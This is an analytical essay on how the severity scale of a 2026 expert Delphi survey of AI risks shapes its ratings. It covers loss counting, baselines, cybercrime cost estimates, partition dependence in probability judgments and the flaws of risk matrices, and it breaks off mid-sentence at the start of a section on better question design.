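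Saeri and colleagues also question the top level, suggesting that authoritarian lock-in (authoritarian rule that nobody can later reverse) might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to more than 1 million. If so, a $100 billion loss is at the same catastrophic level as an outcome as bad as 100 million deaths, which works out to $1,000 per death.

This doubt could change the study's ranking. Power centralisation came fourth by mean severity, only 0.02 points behind the three leaders, with an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance. If all of the 18.0% referred to lock-in as bad as 100 million deaths, and all of the 21.5% referred to disasters that kill just over a million people, the expected harm would be equivalent to 18 million deaths for power centralisation and about 215,000 for dangerous capabilities. The real answers were surely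 more mixed, but the example shows how much the ranking can depend on weighing lock-in against deaths, which the experts never had to do.

Descriptions can also be easier to satisfy than the designers intended. The scale defines catastrophic infrastructure damage as "continental to global infrastructure collapse", and its example is multiple countries without power. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal both lost power for much of a day. That blackout fits the example, which has no minimum duration, but almost nobody would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

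The researchers had a reasonable motive for including these columns anyway. If a scale covered only deaths and money, a risk such as discrimination could reach a high level only by killing people or costing them money. Yet one expert who rated discrimination relied mainly on those two units, even though differential treatment had its own column. The expert predicted that the total cost would exceed $2 billion a year and that it would be hard to keep below $20 billion even with pragmatic mitigations. People seem to focus on numbers even when a description fits the harm better.

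Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to "systematic voter suppression", but don't answer. They propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would try to agree on the anchors. The experts might not succeed, because people who share the same facts can still disagree about how much democracy is worth. The study could at least measure that disagreement, which the present scale hides by giving everyone the same table.

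### AI welfare

AI welfare had no column of its own, so experts who rated that risk had to use the column for human and civil rights. They first had to decide whose harm to rate. The question could be about AI systems that suffer, or about people who make bad decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems suffer.

One rater thought that current AI systems very probably have no welfare to harm, but that confusion about AI welfare would almost certainly lead people to make decisions that cause low or medium levels of harm. Someone who agreed but considered only harm to the AI systems could have put nearly all 100 points on "negligible". Saeri and colleagues report the same split in the answers about who is responsible for the risk.

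Counting the victims is no easier. The catastrophic anchor for rights refers to harm "affecting millions across continents". A company can run many copies of one AI model at once, in data centres on several continents, and each copy may handle many conversations. A popular system could pass the threshold in a day if every conversation counts as a separate victim, but there may never be enough AI systems to pass it if each model counts as only one.

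The scale also cannot show how bad the worst case might be. The expert who was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing added that the remaining possibility could involve suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming to date. If the expert gave "catastrophic" a one-in-a-million chance, the mean severity would be 1.000004 out of 5, the same as if the unlikely outcome were a $100 billion loss.

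Animals raise a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues say their study probably undercounts harm to animals, because the scale covers effects on people and institutions. If an AI system that managed farms made life worse for a billion chickens without reducing profits or damaging the environment, an expert who followed the table would have to rate the harm "negligible".

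## Which losses count toward a threshold?

Suppose criminals use AI to steal data from companies 40,000 times over five years. A typical theft costs $3 million, the worst costs $500 million, and the thefts together cost about $120 billion. On the scale of the 2026 Delphi study, the typical theft is "substantial", the worst is "severe" and the total is "catastrophic". Two experts who agreed on all these figures could still choose levels two steps apart if one rated a typical theft and the other rated the total.

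The experts' table of levels gave dollar ranges but didn't specify which of these sums to compare with them. It also didn't specify whether someone else's gain offsets a loss, what to assume the world would have looked like without AI, or how much of a harm to attribute to AI when other causes contributed.

### One disaster or a five-year total?

Some experts rated the total harm over the survey's five years. The expert who treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic in a comment on false information also doubted that anyone could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years, the equivalent five-year total. The expert who put a yearly cost on discrimination also doubted that mitigations could keep deaths below 100 over the whole period.

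Other comments describe individual incidents. An expert on privacy expected "frequent substantial incidents", some severe events and rare catastrophes, and a comment on AI security uses almost the same words. If these experts had been adding up the harm, the frequent incidents would have shifted their answers to a higher level, since 100 leaks costing $50 million each total $5 billion, which is "severe". They may instead have divided their 100 points according to how common they expected incidents of each size to be. Five points for "catastrophic" would then mean that one incident in 20 is a catastrophe, which is far more alarming than a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

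Saeri and colleagues selected three to five comments per risk and removed all identifiers, so the comments show that interpretations differed but not how often. One person may have written several of the comments that mention $20 billion a year. The experts also read each other's comments between rounds, so the yearly figure could have spread from one person to others.

The table's wording supported both readings. Its infrastructure column describes events, such as a city-wide power outage, and its privacy column mostly describes breaches. But other columns include "institutionalized discrimination" and "authoritarian lock-in," which are lasting conditions that usually build up from many decisions.

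California's SB 53 avoids this ambiguity by requiring the harm to come from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would total $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, without meeting its definition. The single-incident requirement suits a law aimed at disasters, but lawyers could still argue about where one incident ends. They might do so, for example, if one gang used one model to defraud 100,000 people in a month.

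For cybercrime, the rating depends almost entirely on whether the scale counts single events or total losses. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and that WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware outbreak that locked computers in many countries, cost up to $10 billion. Even WannaCry was only "severe" as a single event, but total cybercrime losses pass the catastrophic threshold about every ten weeks.

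A cyberattack that was catastrophic in the everyday sense would be very different from ordinary cybercrime. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, such an attack on the US power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

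### The nearly empty bottom level

If losses are totalled worldwide, the lowest level is almost unusable, even for an expert who considers only money. Its limit of $10,000 over five years is less than $6 a day for the whole world. In the British business survey that Lukosiute and colleagues used, the worst cyber incident at an affected company cost £8,260 on average, or about $10,700. A single incident of that size would exceed the limit if AI had caused it.

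Some experts' point allocations reflect this. One who rated disinformation put negligible and minor harm at 0.1% because the use of AI in Russian and Ukrainian disinformation operations had already led to deaths. Another, who rated discrimination, gave 70 points to "substantial" and 30 to "severe", leaving none for "negligible". That expert expected biased hiring, credit and healthcare systems to affect millions of people.

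An expert who put many points on "negligible" was therefore not necessarily more optimistic. Someone who thinks most AI errors are trivial but expects billions of them could choose "negligible" when picturing a typical error and "severe" when adding them up.

### When somebody else gains

The million software engineers who lose $100 billion in pay raise a different problem, because their former employers keep the money. Suppose the employers buy AI services for $30 billion to do the same work, and the AI companies spend all of it on electricity, chips and other resources. The effect on society then depends on what the engineers do next.

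| | Engineers are out of work for a year | Engineers find jobs at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' loss | $100B | $20B |
| Employers' gain | $70B | $70B |
| Net effect on society | $30B loss | $50B gain |

The engineers' loss is the gross loss, and the bottom row shows the net effect, which is the employers' gain minus that loss. The invented figures assume that the new jobs produce as much as they pay and take no work from anyone else. If the engineers stay idle, their gross loss is "catastrophic" on the Delphi scale, but the net loss of $30 billion falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". If they find new jobs, there is no net loss.

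Economists call a payment a transfer if it moves money between people without using up resources. When the engineers are idle, $70 billion of their loss is a transfer to their employers. The other $30 billion is a real loss to society, because the AI companies use up resources to do work that the engineers could have done.

An expert rating the risk of inequality and unemployment has good reason to ignore employers' gains, since inequality is about who loses. A net figure would show an improvement if a million families were ruined and shareholders gained slightly more than those families lost. But a finance ministry that wants to know whether the economy will shrink needs the net figure. The Delphi experts had to use one dollar column for both purposes. One of them, rating AI systems that work less well for some groups, noted that some companies would gain from the poor performance and asked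 whether this made it "a wash".

Theft is also mostly a transfer, though few people would subtract the thief's profit from the victim's loss. Of the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, about $275 billion is direct loss, which they define as money that passes to criminals. The other $225 billion or so pays for investigation, repair and prevention. That spending is a loss even if one counts the criminals' gains, because the people doing this work could have been doing something more useful.

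Victims usually report the amount originally stolen, but may later recover part of it from a bank, an insurer or the police. An insurance payment only moves the loss to the insurer, while money that the police freeze and return reduces the total loss to victims, banks and insurers. According to FBI sources cited by Lukosiute and colleagues, one FBI team freezes or recovers about 70% of the funds in certain cases of business email fraud. The share is much lower for cybercrime as a whole.

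Counting only gross losses can also make useful technology look like a disaster. The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* starts from claims that cybercrime costs more than $1 trillion a year. If so, anything that made attackers 1% more productive would add over $10 billion in damage, and the post raises the question of whether society should therefore ban meaningful improvements to software. One could avoid that conclusion by doubting the trillion-dollar claims or by also counting the software's benefits.

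Lukosiute and colleagues similarly note that AI helps defenders, so its net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. They add that small businesses, underfunded public agencies and poorer countries may not get the better defences. A net effect of zero could therefore include large losses for hospitals, offset by large savings for banks.

### The world without AI

The expert who asked about companies that gain also wondered whether the survey meant "some notion of absolute harm" or a comparison with a world without AI. The example was a formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are therefore less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The expert supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. The formula is a simple statistical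 model, but the same question arises with any AI system that makes predictions about patients.

Working out how many of these deaths the formula causes means deciding what doctors would have done without it. In the invented figures below, 200 patients a year die waiting because the formula made them look too healthy.

| What doctors would do instead | Deaths each year without the formula | Formula's effect over five years | Level |
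|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone an accurate blood test | 0 | 1,000 more deaths | Severe |
| Give the test only to patients whose insurance pays | 190 | 50 more deaths | Substantial |
| Guess from symptoms | 300 | 500 fewer deaths | No harm |

The expert also pointed out that the patients whom the formula fails might not have insurance cover for the more expensive test. In the table, poor insurance makes the formula look less harmful. That is the right answer for a hospital considering whether to abandon the formula tomorrow, since doing so would save few lives. But it would be a bad reason to leave the formula uncorrected if a statistician could fix it in a week.

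The Delphi survey gave no such baseline. AI continues to spread in both of its scenarios, so the difference between them shows how much experts expect mitigations to help, not how much harm AI adds. One expert could therefore compare 2030 with a world that never had AI, while another compared it with a world with the AI of 2025. The first would count existing deepfake fraud as harm from AI, and the second would count only an increase in it.

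### How much of cybercrime is due to AI?

Even with an agreed baseline, experts have to decide how much of a harm to attribute to AI when it is one of several causes. The expert on false information cited scam losses in Australia of about $10 billion a year and said that many scammers now use AI. The expert then counted the entire worldwide cost of scams as harm from AI, although people ran scams long before they had AI.

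A comment on the loss of a shared reality goes further, listing the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements during the Covid pandemic, and suggests that the scale may need a level above "catastrophic". Much of the disagreement over Covid came before the release of ChatGPT. By contrast, an expert on toxic content thought such content "alone" was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because other things would also have to go wrong, such as a widespread collapse of institutions. An expert who reasoned this way about the war in Ukraine might attribute none of the war's losses to AI.

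Cybercrime is a useful test because researchers have tried to measure its total cost. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and then built their own estimate from three parts.

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues started from a British government survey of 2,180 companies. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or corrupted software. Multiplying these shares by the £8,260 cost of the worst incident gives about $726 per company. The researchers then tripled this to allow for smaller incidents, scaled it up to all British employers and the public sector, and multiplied it by about 32, the ratio of the world's economic output to Britain's. This gave roughly $175 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

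For individuals, they used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of cybercrime. They adjusted this for inflation and other kinds of crime, then scaled it up to the world, which gave about $200 billion. That estimate rests largely on what roughly a hundred people said they had lost, because about $38 of the $49 came from bank and card fraud, and only about 1% of respondents had lost money to it. They added $100 billion for spending on prevention, half of what market research firms report for all cybersecurity spending.

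The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The wide interval is appropriate because several of the multipliers are guesses. The paper is also inconsistent about the six crimes' share of cybercrime against individuals in 2024, which is 14% in its table but 30% in the calculation. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to nearly $750 billion, which is still inside the interval. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and victims' distress.

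Lukosiute and colleagues calculated how large an AI-driven increase in cybercrime would matter, without estimating AI's share. They found that a 20% increase would add $100 billion in losses a year. A much smaller increase would reach $100 billion if losses can build up over five years, as on the Delphi scale.

| Cost of cybercrime per year | Increase that adds $100B in one year | Increase that adds $100B over five years |
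|---|---|---|
| $100B | 100% | 20% |
| $500B | 20% | 4% |
| $1T | 10% | 2% |

Better-written scam emails could cause a 4% increase without any new kind of attack. Nobody could see that increase in the data, because the uncertainty about the total is many times larger. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware and changes in hiring by fraud operations. An expert who is sure that AI-assisted cybercrime will or won't reach $100 billion by 2030 is therefore relying on a judgment that can't be checked against current statistics.

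They also calculate that an increase of only 0.2% would add $1 billion a year, the amount specified in SB 53. But the extra damage would come from many separate crimes, so it would not meet the law's definition. They think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may be broader, because it refers to "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" without requiring a single catastrophic event. But a company could argue that a million slightly more convincing emails are not sophisticated attacks.

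These calculations count only the extra crime that AI causes. Another method is to count every crime in which someone used AI. Suppose scams that involve AI account for half of the $200 billion a year that individuals lose, and that using AI increased the losses from those scams by 10%. Counting all the losses from those scams gives $100 billion a year, or $500 billion over five years, which is "catastrophic". Counting only the extra losses gives about $9 billion a year, or $45 billion over five years, which is not catastrophic.

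### Inflation and late deaths

The Delphi scale doesn't specify which year's dollars it uses. Lukosiute and colleagues raised losses from 2020 by 25% to express them in 2024 prices. If prices rose by another 25% over the survey's five years, a $100 billion loss in 2030 would be worth $80 billion in 2025 dollars. That would make the threshold somewhat easier to reach, but the effect is small compared with the others. Ordinary inflation would not make $10 trillion a routine expense, since it is about a tenth of what the world now produces in a year, although the expert who wanted a level above "catastrophic" suggested that training one AI model might cost that much in five years.

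Deaths can also occur after the survey's five-year period, which ends in September 2030. If someone released an engineered virus that August, it might kill 200,000 people by the end of September and another 900,000 the following year. The harm would be "severe" if only deaths within the period count, but "catastrophic" if all deaths from a release within the period count.

This matters most for environmental harm, because carbon emissions from data centres before 2030 will go on warming the planet for decades. Even with mitigations, the panel gave "catastrophic" environmental harm an average of 12%. If three of that risk's 34 raters had each moved 50 points to "catastrophic" because they counted later deaths, they would have raised the average by more than four percentage points, enough to lift it from below 10% to 12%.

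## How do the number and width of levels change the ratings?

Two experts with the same knowledge can give different ratings because their scales have different numbers of levels. Suppose they agree on which losses to count but have no idea how bad a risk will be, so each divides 100 points equally among the levels on her scale. The expert with five levels gives the top level, "catastrophic", a 20% chance, while the expert with ten levels gives it 10%, even though both scales define "catastrophic" the same way.

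People's probability judgments depend partly on how outcomes are divided into categories, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. The usual explanation is that people start by giving every category they have in mind an equal probability (an "ignorance prior") and then adjust too little for what they know.

### Will Sunday be the hottest day?

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) described the same event in two ways that suggest different numbers of outcomes. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two outcomes, so dividing the probability equally gives each 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes with 1/7 each.

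The students in the experiment also answered similar questions about a sports league and a company's share price. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports that 19% of answers were one half when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 8% when it suggested the full list of days, teams or companies. With the full-list wording, 49% of answers were an equal share of that list, compared with 19% with the two-outcome wording.

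To rule out the possibility that a longer list simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the chance that the week's warmest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking about separate days should now raise the estimate from 50% towards 71%. The average answer was 61% with the two-outcome wording and 72% with the seven-day wording.

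The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Participants learned that a company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with wording that brought the other applicants to mind.

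These experiments were small, with 20 to 74 people per group. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five with 603 American adults and judged the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker. The table gives their participants' average answers, and the final column shows an estimate of how strongly equal shares influenced those answers.

| Event | Equal share, two outcomes or full list | Average answer, two outcomes or full list | Estimated weight on equal shares |
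|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team league | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 4% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 47% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 31% |

The estimates assume that each answer is a weighted average of an equal share and what the person would otherwise believe:

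answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

Clemen and Ulu use a model of this general type in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. If both groups hold the same beliefs on average, subtracting one group's answer from the other's cancels out the belief. w is then the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the equal shares. For the Sunday question, that is about 5 points divided by 36, or 15%.

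The weights vary a great deal, and the two lowest are uncertain. Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference for the share price, and only one of their two tests detected one for the sports league. The original study also offered people a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if a particular share rose most that day. With the two-outcome wording, 23% chose the gamble, compared with 11% with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. However, only the original participants had a chance of winning real money from the gamble.

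People still seem to show partition dependence when real money is at stake. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of it in experiments, in markets where traders bet on economic statistics, and in horse racing. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, and bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that another explanation might account for any one of their four studies, but argue that none accounts for all four.

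### Twenty points per level

A severity scale lists its categories explicitly rather than suggesting them through wording. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) examined this method, in which an analyst lists every possible outcome and asks for a probability for each. In five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an equal share for each outcome. This happened with continuous quantities as well as separate events, which is relevant because severity scales divide deaths and dollars, both continuous quantities, into levels.

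Fox and Clemen also found that people who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias. Top experts in decision analysis still showed some, so knowing how to assess probabilities does not fully prevent it. The participants in the 2026 Delphi study rated only risks in which they claimed expertise, which should have reduced the bias. But a specialist in AI security may know how attackers use a model and still have little idea whether a million people will die as a result.

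Someone might reasonably give more probability to an outcome because it has its own category. The list may remind them of something they had overlooked, or they may infer that the organisers consider each outcome plausible. Fox and Clemen found that such explanations could not fully account for their results.

People show a similar pattern when they divide money. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a college community divided financial aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the amount for households earning $75,000 or less varied greatly with how the researchers drew the brackets. Dividing 100 points among levels of harm looks like a similar task, but people may spread aid across brackets because they think that is fair, and fairness is not a reason to spread points in a forecast.

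Splitting the probability equally among five levels gives each 20%. The published chances of catastrophic harm range from just over 5%, for the least dangerous risks with mitigations in place, to 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities without mitigations. A pull towards 20% would therefore raise nearly all of these figures, the lowest ones most, and slightly reduce the 21.5%.

Suppose that experts' answers gave a 25% weight to an equal split across the levels, which is within the range in the replication table. An expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would then report a 5% chance, so the lowest ratings in the study could come entirely from this effect. A reported chance of 10% would correspond to a belief of 6.7%, a reported 12.8% to a belief of 10.4%, and a reported 21.5% to a belief of 22%. Saeri and colleagues counted 18 of their 24 risks as reaching 10%, but any risk with a reported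 chance between 10% and 12.5% would fall below that line after correcting for this effect.

On the same assumption, an expert who believes in a 6.7% chance of catastrophe would give different answers on different scales.

| Change to the scale | Number of levels | Reported chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10.0% |
| Merge "negligible" and "minor" | 4 | 11.3% |
| Divide "negligible" in two | 6 | 9.2% |
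| Divide "catastrophic" in two and add the answers | 6 | 13.3% |

A designer could thus move a risk across the 10% line by dividing a level that has nothing to do with catastrophes. Dividing "negligible" would be natural, since that level is almost unusable for worldwide totals, and doing so would make the risk look less catastrophic.

The 25% is only an assumption, and the Delphi experts did not simply split their points equally. Equal shares would give a mean severity of 3.0 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The panel gave competitive dynamics a higher mean (3.49) but a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6%), which is possible only if it favoured the middle and upper-middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues report that experts put considerable probability on both the catastrophic level and the range from "substantial" to "severe", and interpret this as uncertainty about the size of the harm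 rather than whether it would occur. Some of that spread could also come from the form, because a pull towards equal shares makes any set of answers look more uncertain.

The published answers can't be used to separate the two explanations, because every expert used the same five levels. Only an experiment could separate them, for example by randomly giving half the experts a scale with "catastrophic" divided at 100 million deaths. If those experts gave a higher total chance of more than a million deaths than the other half, the division would have caused the difference.

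### Percentages, odds and very small chances

When a probability is tiny, the answer format can affect people's estimates even more than the number of categories does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would become extinct by 2100. The median answer was several percent when people used percentages, but far below one in a million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

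The examples and the odds format changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which had the larger effect. The lower answer also isn't necessarily better, because someone who reads about the chance of being struck by lightning may use it to judge the chance of extinction, even though the two are alike only in seeming unlikely. Still, the result establishes that many respondents had no stable number in mind.

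Professionals can show a milder version of the same problem. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge the chance that psychiatric patients would harm someone. When the answer scale distinguished more finely among small probabilities, the clinicians gave lower estimates. Teaching them how to make such judgments didn't eliminate the difference, and neither did asking how many patients out of 100 would be violent. These clinicians assessed dangerous patients for a living and the scale still affected their estimates, which weakens the usual defence of expert panels, that specialists have already thought about the question.

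On the Delphi experts' scale, a chance of 1 in 10,000 was a hundredth of a point. They could use fractions, but people used to whole percentages may well choose either 0 or 1. Choosing 1 would make the chance look a hundred times as large.

Rounding of this kind still adds less than one point per expert, so it could not turn a negligible chance into the panel's 21.5%. The format could explain much of that figure only if it changed what experts considered plausible, as it apparently did for the public. Nobody has tested this with the 24 AI risks.

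Asking for a range instead of a single probability doesn't solve the problem of equal shares. In the two studies in *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Their ranges shifted with the number of categories, even though they could have expressed ignorance with a very wide range.

### What a mean severity of 2.55 leaves out

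The Delphi study's main ranking reduces each set of five probabilities to one number. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains the calculation. The levels count as 1 to 5, and mean severity is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. In the chart's example, the probabilities from "negligible" to "catastrophic" are 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5%:

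0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Adding exceedance probabilities gives the same answer. In the example, the chance of harm at or above "minor" is 80%, and the chances for the next three levels are 50%, 20% and 5%. These sum to 1.55, and adding 1 for the bottom level gives 2.55.

This second calculation shows that the score implicitly gives every threshold the same weight. A one-point fall in the chance of losing more than $10,000 improves the score as much as a one-point fall in the chance of losing more than $100 billion. When mitigations lower a risk's mean severity, the reduction could come from either end of the scale.

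Calculating in dollars gives very different results. The table uses a typical loss for each level. For "catastrophic", this is the level's minimum, $100 billion. For the three levels between "negligible" and "catastrophic", it is ten times the level's minimum and a tenth of its maximum.

| Level | Probability | Adds to mean severity | Typical loss | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | 0.20 | $1,000 | $200 |
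| Minor | 30% | 0.60 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Substantial | 30% | 0.90 | $10M | $3M |
| Severe | 15% | 0.60 | $1B | $150M |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 0.25 | $100B | $5B |
| Total | 100% | 2.55 | | about $5.15B |

The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for a tenth of the mean severity score but 97% of the expected loss in dollars. "Substantial" harm contributes more to the score than any other level but very little to the expected loss.

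Two risks can therefore have the same score and very different consequences. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm has a mean severity of 3.0, and so does a risk with an even chance of "negligible" or "catastrophic" harm. With the losses in the table, the first has an expected loss of $10 million and the second $50 billion, which is 5,000 times as much. The gap is wider for deaths. If "substantial" harm means about ten deaths and "catastrophic" harm means a million, the expected tolls are about 10 and 500,000.

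The vertical axis of MIT FutureTech's chart shows the probability of "substantial" harm or worse. The risk that is certain to cost $10 million scores 100% on this axis, and the one that might cost $100 billion scores only 50%. The two points are equally far to the right, so the smaller loss appears directly above the larger one. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* explains that points further up and to the right are more severe and more likely. A reader who followed this guidance would rank the $10 million loss as the more urgent problem.

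The axes also aren't separate measurements of severity and likelihood, because both come from the same five probabilities. Moving probability from "minor" to "substantial" harm pushes a risk both up and to the right. If the dots fell along a rising line, much of that pattern would follow from the arithmetic, though readers might take it to mean that severe AI risks also tend to be likely.

Mean severity has the advantage of being more stable than expected loss. "Catastrophic" has no upper limit, so someone has to choose a typical loss for it, and that choice almost entirely determines the expected loss. If the typical loss is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected loss in the example rises from about $5 billion to about $500 billion, although the experts' answers are unchanged. A few alarmed experts can have a similar effect on an average in dollars. On a scale from 1 to 5, no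 single answer can move the mean very far, but the mean is also less informative about the outcomes that would do the most damage.

### Wide levels and narrow ones

The levels of the Delphi scale also differ in width, measured by how many tenfold increases each one spans.

| Level | Deaths | Powers of ten | Financial loss | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None | None | $10,000 to $1M | 2 |
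| Substantial | 1 to 99 | 2 | $1M to $100M | 2 |
| Severe | About 100 to 1 million | 4 | $100M to $10B | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 1 million to 8 billion | About 4 | $100B or more | No limit |

The table counts "casualties" as deaths and stops at the present world population. In dollars, the levels below "catastrophic" are fairly regular in width, apart from a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In deaths, "severe" is far wider than the level below it.

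A safety measure that cut an epidemic's death toll from 900,000 to 200 would leave the rating at "severe", but one that cut a financial loss from $101 million to $99 million would lower the rating to "substantial". An organisation that judged its work by changes in level would count only the second as an improvement.

The widths of the levels also make "catastrophic" easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. A death toll at the bottom of "severe" has to grow ten-thousandfold to become catastrophic, while a financial loss has to grow a thousandfold. If large disasters follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, one in 100 of the disasters that become "severe" through deaths will kill a million people. For losses with the same exponent, about one in 32 will pass $100 billion.

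Equal shares look especially odd on levels this wide, because they feel neutral but imply an extreme view of how disasters grow. An expert who puts 20 points on each level, thinking only of deaths, gives a 40% chance of more than about 100 deaths and a 20% chance of more than a million. This implies that half of all disasters that kill more than about 100 people would kill more than a million. Many floods, earthquakes and epidemics have killed more than 100 people, but very few have killed a million.

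The panel's own figures partly fit this pattern. For dangerous capabilities, a mean severity of 3.49 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe allow at most a 76% chance of harm that is "severe" or worse, so catastrophes make up at least 28% of those outcomes. A pull towards equal shares would produce this result, but the experts may also have had good reasons for it. A self-spreading system or an engineered virus might not behave like an earthquake, and many of their catastrophes may have involved money or political power instead of deaths.

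### Risk matrices

Wide severity levels cause more trouble when an organisation combines them with levels of likelihood. A risk matrix, like the one in the US military standard, combines the two in a grid. Louis Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, analysed their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

One of Cox's complaints is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. For example, a cell for "severe" financial losses with a probability of 10–50% would include both a 10% chance of losing $100 million (an expected loss of $10 million) and a 50% chance of losing $10 billion (an expected loss of $5 billion). The second expected loss is 500 times as large, but the matrix gives both risks the same priority. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks,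 in some cases less than 10%.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed with a four-cell grid. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it and "medium" otherwise. In Cox's example, more serious harms are less likely, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75.

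| Risk | Probability | Severity | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Risk A is more than twice as large as either of the others but has the lowest rating. Under Cox's assumption, every "low" risk is larger than 0.125 and every "medium" risk is smaller. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a manager who followed the matrix would always choose wrongly between a "low" and a "medium" risk and would do better by tossing a coin.

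AI risks may be close to this pattern, because common harms such as scams usually do limited damage each time, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and terrible. But the reversal depends on how closely the risks follow the pattern. If probability and severity were unrelated, the same grid would order pairs correctly more often than incorrectly.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Delphi study. Its experts didn't have to choose a single cell, and although MIT calls its chart an "interactive matrix", each risk has exact coordinates. But the severity scale still compresses differences before the risks are plotted, because 200 deaths and 900,000 deaths are both rated 4.

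People who defend matrices usually want them for coarse sorting. A hospital or a small company may have 60 hazards, no data and one afternoon to decide which five to investigate. The four-cell grid can help with that. Every "high" risk on it is larger than 0.25 and every "low" risk is smaller, so a "high" risk is always larger than a "low" one, however probability and severity are related. Cox himself treated this as a minimum requirement for a good matrix. The "medium" rating is then a useful buffer between risks that need attention and risks that can wait. The defence fails when managers use the ratings to rank every risk or divide a budget, which is tempting once they have a finished matrix.

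It also assumes that people can put a hazard in the right cell. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, had people use a matrix to rate hazards from public leisure activities. People gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and a lot of this variation remained after they had taken time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt traced much of the disagreement to people's beliefs and worldviews. More careful labels probably wouldn't reduce that disagreement much, although they might prevent some confusion over words.

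The colours of a risk matrix may also bias people's judgements. In two randomised studies, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023, *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*) found preliminary evidence that people place extra value on reducing a risk if the reduction moves it into a differently coloured cell. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers, as most AI experts would be.

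*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies of matrix designs with 2,699 participants. A matrix did not always convey the risks better than plain text. But when each level was a multiple of the one before, people understood the matrix better if the labels also grew by multiplication rather than in equal steps. Changing the labels did not affect which risks they preferred to reduce.

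## How can a severity question be asked better?

"How severe is AI-enabled fraud?" leaves each expert to choose the period, the place, the baseline and AI's share of the blame. A survey organiser can make those choices instead and print them in the question:

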